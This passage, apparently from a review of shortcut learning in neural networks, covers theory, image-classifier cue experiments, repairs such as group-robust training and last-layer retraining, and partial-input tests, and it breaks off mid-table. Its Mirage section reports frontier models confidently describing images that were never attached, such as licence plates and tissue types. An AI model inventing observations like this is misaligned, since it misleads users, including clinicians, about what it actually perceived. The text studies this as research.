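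The theorem covers data whose classes a single flat boundary can separate. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) removed that restriction for networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, the units that will matter line up along a few directions. The data determine these directions regardless of the number of units, so a wider network does not start out with richer features. For one kind of data, they also showed that the bias grows stronger late in training, as the loss approaches zero. This suggests that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new tasks, and their experiments with stacked digits and photographs supported this.

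### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than the number of cuts. The background of a photograph, for instance, usually covers more pixels than the animal does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*꜀ for the intended feature, and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

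*x* = αₛ*w*ₛ*z*ₛ + α꜀*w*꜀*z*꜀

Here *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are fixed random directions, and the two α values set how strongly each feature appears in the input. The best possible classifier's output would not depend on the α values, since it could undo any scaling. A network's shortcut bias can therefore be defined as how much more it relies on the shortcut than the best classifier does.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the available feature. Linear networks had little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

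Hermann and colleagues derived the same contrast mathematically for very wide networks with two layers. Linear networks are equally sensitive to both features, whatever their strengths α. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The ReLU network would therefore be more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature was about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, including that the examples of each class lie close together, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact ratio.

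In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the circle even when the square predicted the label better. The effect also appeared in more natural images. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against land or water, removing the colour or parts of the background made networks better at classifying birds in misleading surroundings.

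### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues found another cause in an example where simplicity cannot be the explanation, because a single cut is enough for either feature. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has 300 numbers:

- The first is the shortcut. It is 10 times a value that matches the label in 90% of examples.
- The second is the label itself.
- The other 298 are random noise.

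A model can be right every time by reading only the second number. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The explanation lies in the margin, *m* = *y* *f*(*x*), which is positive when the model's answer is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little by increasing the margins. Earlier work had proved that when some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, training a linear model moves it towards the max-margin classifier. Among the linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

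Keeping the weights small favours the shortcut. To get a margin of 1 from the second number, the model needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 is enough, and its square is 0.01. The model can handle the examples where the shortcut is wrong by memorising their noise. With 298 noise values per example, the noise in any two examples is almost unrelated, so weights fitted to one example's noise raise its margin a lot and barely affect the others. Suppose the shortcut is wrong in only three of 1,000 examples. Using the shortcut and memorising the three exceptions takes weights whose squares add up to about 0.13, far less than the 1 that the perfect rule needs.

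Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin model almost certainly depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the shortcut is wrong on fewer than a tenth of the training examples, and the number of inputs and the scale of the shortcut are large enough. On new examples where the shortcut is wrong, the model does no better than guessing. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

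They also prove that training could avoid the shortcut by favouring equal margins. When there are more examples than inputs, the only linear model that gives every training example the same margin is the one that reads only the perfect feature. They therefore designed losses that push all the margins towards a common value, for example by adding a penalty on the square of the model's output. On a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain identities are a shortcut for predicting toxicity, these losses raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%, which still left almost a third of the group's comments misclassified.

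Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are not the only cause. They studied linear networks and data that fall into clusters, with the shortcut holding in the largest ones. They used the squared-error loss, which gives each output a fixed target and so does not reward ever larger margins. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the influence of a cluster on the trained network is

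π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. As an invented example, take two clusters with centres at distance 1 and a variance of 0.09. A cluster with 45% of the data has an influence of 0.83, and one with 5% has an influence of 0.36. If the variance were almost zero, both would be close to 1. The advantage of the common cluster therefore comes from unequal numbers combined with ordinary variation in the data.

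Lim and colleagues also prove that, as the penalty on outputs becomes very strong, the network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which still leans towards the shortcut. Margins cannot explain Shah and colleagues' results, since a network that used all 50 features would have had a much larger margin than the networks they trained. Simplicity, availability and margins seem to be separate causes of shortcut learning that often act together.

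### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine a rule's simplicity and its accuracy in a single quantity, and show how the balance between them depends on the amount of data. Imagine sending someone the labels for *N* photographs that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information the rule's imperfect predictions make necessary. Leaving out the uncertainty that no rule could remove, the length of the message is

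total bits = (bits to describe the rule) + *N* × (bits wasted per label).

The hypothesis is that a neural network learns whichever rule makes this total smallest. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data, so the rule with the smallest total can change as *N* increases. The table compares three rules, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Rule | Bits to describe | Bits wasted per label | Total at *N* = 1,000 | Total at *N* = 50,000 | Total at *N* = 1,000,000 |
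|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: go by the background | 200 | 0.25 | **450** | 12,700 | 250,200 |
| Robust: go by the animal | 1,200 | 0.05 | 1,250 | **3,700** | 51,200 |
| Use every environmental cue as well | 11,200 | 0 | 11,200 | 11,200 | **11,200** |

The robust rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per label, so it becomes the better choice at *N* = 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000. The third rule takes another 10,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.05 bits per label, so the robust rule is the best choice only until *N* = 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000.

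More data therefore removes shortcuts at first and later introduces subtler ones. A model with enough photographs might learn to recognise where each was taken and use what it has learned about the animals there. This improves its predictions for familiar places but may mislead it in a new one. Below 200,000 examples, simplicity bias keeps the model from learning such cues, because they are too complicated to be worth using.

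The switching points also depend on how well the shortcut predicts the label. If the background wasted only 0.10 bits per label instead of 0.25, the switch to the robust rule would not come until *N* = 20,000. Collecting photographs from more varied places makes the background less predictive, so the switch comes earlier.

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple shortcut, and small patterns at the edge of the image were a complicated one. For each feature, they trained networks on data where only that feature predicted the label, and added up the networks' excess loss on new examples until they had fully learned the rule. They used this sum as the number of bits needed to describe the rule. They then predicted how much data networks with access to competing features would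 need to switch from one to the other. The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments.

Measuring simplicity by speed of learning carries some risk of circularity, because networks naturally learn first what they learn quickly. But the researchers measured each feature separately and then predicted the switching point when features competed, and that prediction could have failed. The networks switched features gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses its own separate features, which is seldom true in real tasks.

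### A proof that the shortcut wins

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a nonlinear network through its whole training and prove that it ends up relying on a shortcut. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. The examples where the shortcut matches the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

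The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and trains by stochastic gradient descent, which means that each step adjusts the weights using a fresh batch of random examples. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn XOR when there is no shortcut. With a strong enough shortcut, and as many training steps as XOR alone would need, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as *d* grows. The network does far worse than guessing on the minority, because it follows the shortcut to the wrong answer almost every time. The proof divides training into three phases:

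1. *Alignment.* In a very short first phase, the sign of each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of the unit's effect on the output.
2. *Rapid growth.* The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a percentage at each step, but the shortcut gets an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √*d*. By the end of this phase the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut.
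3. *Suppression.* For most of the training, the shortcut weights grow more slowly, and they hold back the learning of XOR.

The suppression has two causes. First, the network is already confident and right about the majority examples, so they contribute very little to further updates, and there are too few minority examples to make up for it. Second, a large shortcut weight largely determines whether a unit switches on. The first two numbers then rarely affect the switching, and the network can't learn XOR unless they do.

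The theorem requires an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero faster than 1/log *d*. In that limit, the information argument applies almost fully, because a rule that uses only the shortcut is wrong on a vanishing share of the data.

When λ, the fraction of examples in which the shortcut is wrong, stays fixed, there are early signs that the network does learn XOR. The shortcut weights stop growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut reaches 1 − λ, which is how often the shortcut is right, and the minority examples can then have an effect. In a simplified model with a single unit, the XOR weight grows from that point at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This is about 0.40 when the shortcut is wrong in 10% of examples and 0.09 when it is wrong in 1%, so rarer exceptions slow learning but don't rule it out.

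Simulations with 100 inputs supported the same conclusion. When λ was large enough, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It also kept the shortcut in separate units, which is consistent with the assumption behind last-layer retraining, a method of repairing such networks.

Batch size can also affect whether training favours the shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat each training example as a player that strengthens either a part of the network that detects the shortcut or a part that detects the intended feature. In their model, computing every update from the whole data set favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the intended feature. They assume that the two parts already exist and do not affect each other. In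 their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias. Random batches do not always prevent shortcut learning, however. LaBonte and Muthukumar used large random batches, and training still favoured the shortcut.

### What the proofs imply for large pretrained models

A network with enough capacity and data does not always find the intended rule, even when that rule has the lowest loss. In several of the proofs, a perfect rule exists and the network could represent it, yet training leads to something else. A low training loss is therefore not enough to show that a model of any size has learned the intended rule.

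The proofs do not show that any particular large model relies on a shortcut, because they mostly concern networks with one or two layers that start from small random weights and learn a single task, often with just one intended feature and one shortcut. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal before it starts a new task. Marty and colleagues suggest that this lowers the number of bits needed to describe the robust rule. If pretraining reduced that number from 1,200 to 400 in the invented example, the robust rule would replace the shortcut at 1,000 examples instead of 5,000. But pretraining might also make the environmental cues easier to describe. If their description shrank from 11,200 bits to 2,200, they would replace the robust rule at 36,000 examples instead of 200,000. We cannot tell which effect is larger without measurements.

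Some evidence suggests that the tendency persists in pretrained image models. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the background also shifted what pretrained networks relied on. Lim and colleagues found that availability in a pretrained ResNet-18 was higher for the shortcut labels than for the true ones on two sets of natural images. However, ResNet-18 is very small by current standards, and neither result concerns language models. Language models learn from vast and varied text, where a cue that works in one document may fail in the next, so the extreme correlation in the XOR theorem poorly describes much of their training.

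The proofs give little support to the strong form of the critique, which holds that such systems cannot understand at all. The same kind of network that fails on the minority group in the XOR task learns XOR when the shortcut is absent. The failure comes from the combination of the data and the training method, and developers can change both.

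## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Researchers test image classifiers with the design Pfungst used on Clever Hans. They take two cues that usually go together, such as an animal and its surroundings, make pictures in which the cues point to different answers, and record which answer the model gives. In a variant, they remove one cue and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Cat shapes in elephant skin

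The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether networks recognise objects by shape, as most researchers had assumed, or by texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One showed a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and had correctly recognised every object and texture before the researchers mixed them.

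Among answers that named one of the two cues, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. The network's design had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

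Another result suggests that ordinary photographs produce that preference because a network can ignore overall shape and still classify them fairly well from local detail. One modified network combined evidence from many patches of a picture, each only 9 pixels square and so too small to show the shape of an object. The right category was among its five best guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 10% of the time on the repainted pictures.

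### The dispute over texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the experiment. The borrowed "texture" also carried colour and pieces of shape. It covered the whole picture, including the background, so the picture contained more texture than shape. And people answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

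They preferred to remove one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. To remove texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and models kept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

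| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape scrambled | Local shape scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well without texture and very badly without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

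The two designs can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a network adds up evidence, with texture contributing 3 points towards an answer and shape contributing 2. When a cat has elephant skin, the network always answers "elephant", by 3 points to 2. But if someone smooths the texture out of an ordinary photograph of a cat, the 2 points from shape may still be enough for the right answer. A network can therefore prefer texture whenever the two cues conflict without needing it to recognise a cat. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, call preferring a cue in a conflict "cue preference" and needing it "feature reliance".

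Removing cues has a difficulty of its own, which is that shuffling 36 squares may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang and colleagues tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described every picture by a fixed set of simple measurements, and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

1 − *J*(altered pictures) / *J*(original pictures),

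which is zero if the categories remain as distinct as before. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the removal of texture than from the disruption of shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the distortions, warping the pictures instead of shuffling squares and removing texture with an ordinary blur. Burgert and colleagues had found that this kind of blur harms shape more than an edge-preserving filter does, preserving 66% on their shape score against the filter's 80%. Some of the accuracy that the networks lost under blur may therefore have come from the loss of shape rather than texture.

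The original pictures also have problems. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture they were looking at. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the intended shape only 4% of the time and the intended texture 21% of the time. The usual score doesn't show these low rates because it is a ratio. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

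Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of pictures from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the old pictures and 0.49 with the new ones. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture outside the object raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did, which supports the objection about backgrounds.

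The 22% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much a network depends on texture. But texture and local shape are both kinds of fine detail, and the older networks clearly depended on fine detail more than people do. The experiments also consistently show that training can change this dependence.

### Cows, birds and backgrounds

The cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona. They gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service, which recognised a cow in an alpine pasture but missed one on a beach, returning labels like "water" and "beach" instead. A few photographs are weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment showed the same problem on a larger scale. Networks trained to identify animals in images from some wildlife cameras made many more mistakes on images from cameras in new places.

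Photographs from different places differ in many ways at once. To isolate the background, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. In training, about 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

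The pictures fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average was high because the difficult groups were rare. Sagawa and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. It scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

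Newer experiments have found background shortcuts that are harder to see. An image can be broken down into fine patterns and coarse ones, which change slowly across the picture and include shading and the general colour of the surroundings. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on objects in four kinds of surroundings, such as grass and rock, and tested them in another. Removing the coarsest patterns from all the pictures raised accuracy by up to 8%. For subjects such as fabrics and tissue samples, it raised accuracy by up to 10% even on new pictures from the same source as the training data. The shortcut was therefore lowering accuracy even without a change in the kind of picture, as Shah and colleagues had found with artificial data.

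### Adversarial examples

A classifier can also use patterns that people cannot see at all. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. An attacker leaves the model's parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss, looking for a change δ that achieves

max ℓ(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*), with the size of δ at most ε,

where ε is small enough that the picture looks the same to a person. The model may then confidently label a photograph of a dog as a cat.

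In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that a model's vulnerability to these attacks comes from what it has learned. A feature here is any function *g* that turns an image *x* into a number, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if *y* × *g*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for every image. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks work by reversing features that are useful but not robust.

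They tested the idea on small pictures in ten categories:

1. They altered each training picture slightly until a network assigned it to a different category, chosen at random.
2. They relabelled the picture with that category. To a person, the collection now looked full of mistakes, such as an obvious dog with the label "cat".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
4. They tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

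The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A harder version gave all the dogs the same wrong label, and did the same for each of the other categories, so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It had learned to recognise real cats from pictures in which nobody could see a cat, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

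Not every adversarial example works like this. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Where the patterns are real, they keep working on new photographs, unlike the grass behind a cow, but fail when someone deliberately interferes with them. By Bell and Wang's account, they would be spurious if judged by likeness to human reasoning and acceptable if judged by generalisability, at least until an attacker appears. A system that uses them is finding true regularities but is still vulnerable to attack.

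### What repairs show about what a network had learned

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the background. Trying to fix the network can help distinguish these cases. If a small adjustment corrects the errors, the network had probably already learned what the birds look like.

Group-robust training, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, changes the training itself. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of the group that is doing worst:

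min over θ of max over *g* of (average loss on group *g*).

In practice, it works like this:

1. The researchers sort the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected shortcut.
2. Every group has a weight. During training, the algorithm raises the weights of groups with a high loss.
3. It updates the parameters using the weighted losses, so the groups that are doing badly have the most influence.
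4. The researchers stop training early, or add a strong penalty on large parameters, so that the network cannot fit every training example perfectly.

The last step was essential because a large network can correctly classify all 56 pictures of waterbirds on land by memorising them. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the algorithm has no high-loss group to favour, even though the network will still fail on new pictures of the same kind. The table shows test accuracy on the birds and the faces.

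| Training | Birds: average | Birds: worst group | Faces: average | Faces: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits every example | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group-robust, until it fits every example | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With ordinary training, stopping early greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. At that stage the network misclassified almost all the exceptions, even in its training data, which suggests that it learned the background first. Group-robust training with early stopping lowered average accuracy by a few points but greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. The same kind of network, with the same pictures, could therefore learn to rely much less on the background. But someone had to know about the shortcut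 beforehand to define the groups.

A much smaller repair, retraining only the last layer, also works. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first tested ordinarily trained networks on pictures of birds against plain grey. One network scored 73.8% on its worst group with the usual Waterbirds pictures. With the backgrounds removed, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Another network had trained on data in which the background always matched the bird, so it could have classified those pictures correctly while ignoring the birds. Its score rose from 38.4% to 94% when the backgrounds were removed.

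These networks could recognise the birds, and the background was outweighing them. In fact, the output for a whole picture was roughly the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggested a repair that changes only the final layer. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of features *h*₁(*x*), *h*₂(*x*) and so on, and the final layer adds them up with weights:

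score = *w*₁*h*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*x*) + …

Kirichenko and colleagues froze the earlier layers, so the features could not change, and refitted the last layer's weights on a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the bird. This method matched or beat the best existing ones on standard tests of spurious correlations. A few minutes of this retraining on one processor also made large ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds and textures.

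The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned about birds from it. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, refitted weights could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% on pictures whose two halves disagreed. Refitting still worked well if the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck, where the contrast in difficulty was greatest. These results suggest that networks usually learn the intended feature despite a strong shortcut, although an extreme one can prevent them from learning it.

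Some repairs don't change any weights. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, used heat maps to find which regions of an image supported the shortcut and which supported the intended task. They then weakened the signals from the shortcut regions and strengthened those from the task regions inside a trained network. This generally narrowed the gaps between groups on five image datasets, including Waterbirds and medical scans. Suppressing the task regions substantially reduced accuracy, so the networks had been using the intended evidence as well as the shortcut.

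These repairs suggest that a network may have learned what cows look like even if it misses one on a beach. Critics can conclude from the failure only that the surroundings had too much influence on the answer. The repairs do little to help users who have not noticed the shortcut.

### Vision-language models

Unlike most of the networks described so far, which can only choose from a fixed list of categories, vision-language models answer questions about images in words. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the original cue-conflict pictures. Most of them relied on shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time, far more often than ResNet-50 but less often than people. Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's rate between 49% and 72%.

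Several newer experiments also suggest that models give more weight to shape when they are trained differently. On their cleaner pictures, Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in two families of large models, OpenCLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language shifts networks from texture towards shape, and *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) reports the same shift in networks first trained on line drawings. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do.

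*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest set of conflicts between visual cues for the models of 2026. It compares models whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, with tens of thousands of people. In one test, the name of one object was written across a picture of another. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the pictured object 29.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for people and 96.5% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. The words therefore affected the largest model much less than they affected people.

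Larger models were not more like people in every way. When a picture combined the coarse patterns of one object with the fine detail of another, people named the first object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. One Gemma model chose the left of two objects 72.2% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models' preferences differed, even within the same family.

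Incidental cues also affect image search. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared how often a feature appears in a model's top results with how often it appears in the whole collection. When they searched a set of faces for "good", one image–text model returned a larger share of smiling people than the set contained, although a smile is a poor clue to whether someone is good.

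The simplest repair is to ask a vision-language model to attend to a particular cue. In the 2026 experiments, suitable prompts made models read the written word, or name the object on a chosen side, nearly every time. Prompts were much less effective when one picture partly covered another and the model had to name the front or the back one. The best rate on two of the models was 68.4%. The researchers then trained a short sequence of extra inputs to the part of each model that processes images, leaving the model itself unchanged. This raised the rate to between 96.9% and 99.3%.

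The same method failed to make the models follow most of the other cues that had resisted prompting in the colour tests, where the red, green and blue parts of a picture each showed a different object. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal features identified those objects less than half the time. This kind of repair seems to need usable information in the features, and here the models had retained little of it.

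## Tests that withhold the information a task should need

The horse stopped answering correctly when Pfungst took away its cue. Researchers can instead take away the information a task is supposed to require, such as the picture in a question about a picture, and measure how much the model's score drops. If the model keeps most of its score, the questions must be answerable some other way. Some researchers train a new model, called a partial-input baseline, on the incomplete examples. Others take a model trained on complete examples and withhold part of the input only during the test.

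### Half a sentence pair and half an argument

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. For each premise in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It gave the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, a similar collection drawn from more kinds of writing. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

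The workers' habits had made the answers predictable. Many made a sentence false by adding a negation, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some habits. Their example described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of a true hypothesis.

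Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test that gives a claim and a reason and asks which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. But it still reached 71% when trained and tested on the pairs of statements alone. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of the questions. In those questions, the statement containing "not" was right 61% of the time.

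Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the answers swapped. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every statement is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer shows whether it is right. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. This result matters more than the 71% because it tested the model on complete arguments and showed that it had no other way to choose the right answer when the cues stopped working.

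### The Mirage study

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, withheld images from four leading models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro. They used six benchmarks, three of them medical, and ran each one with and without the images while keeping the prompts the same. Their "mirage score" is

(accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

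These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%. Guessing matters less when questions have more options. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects with four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, a mirage score of 63%. Subtracting 25 percentage points for guessing from both scores lowers the mirage score to 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

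Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. Their result for Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, contradicts this. The model got 37.9% right without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 percentage points, slightly more than the score without them.

The researchers wrote 200 questions about images but attached no images and gave no hint that any were missing. On average, the models answered with confident visual detail more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate number and a count of ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. The researchers also falsely told Gemini-3-Pro that a medical image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for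 each of five image types. It reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from a benchmark called ReXVQA, leaving out the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is a partial-input baseline, like the one Gururangan and colleagues trained. Its success is strong evidence that the wording of the questions gives away answers, but it is not evidence of how the radiologists or the larger models reached theirs.

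In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that the model answers cautiously when told to guess, and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if the image were there. This is possible, but the inference rests on one model and one change of wording, and they acknowledge that they did not examine the mechanism directly. Separately, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned something about those benchmarks in training.

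### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing a set of models on an existing benchmark. Every model first answers all the questions without images. The researchers discard any question that at least one model got right, then test all the models on the rest with the images restored. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
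|---|---|---|---|---|
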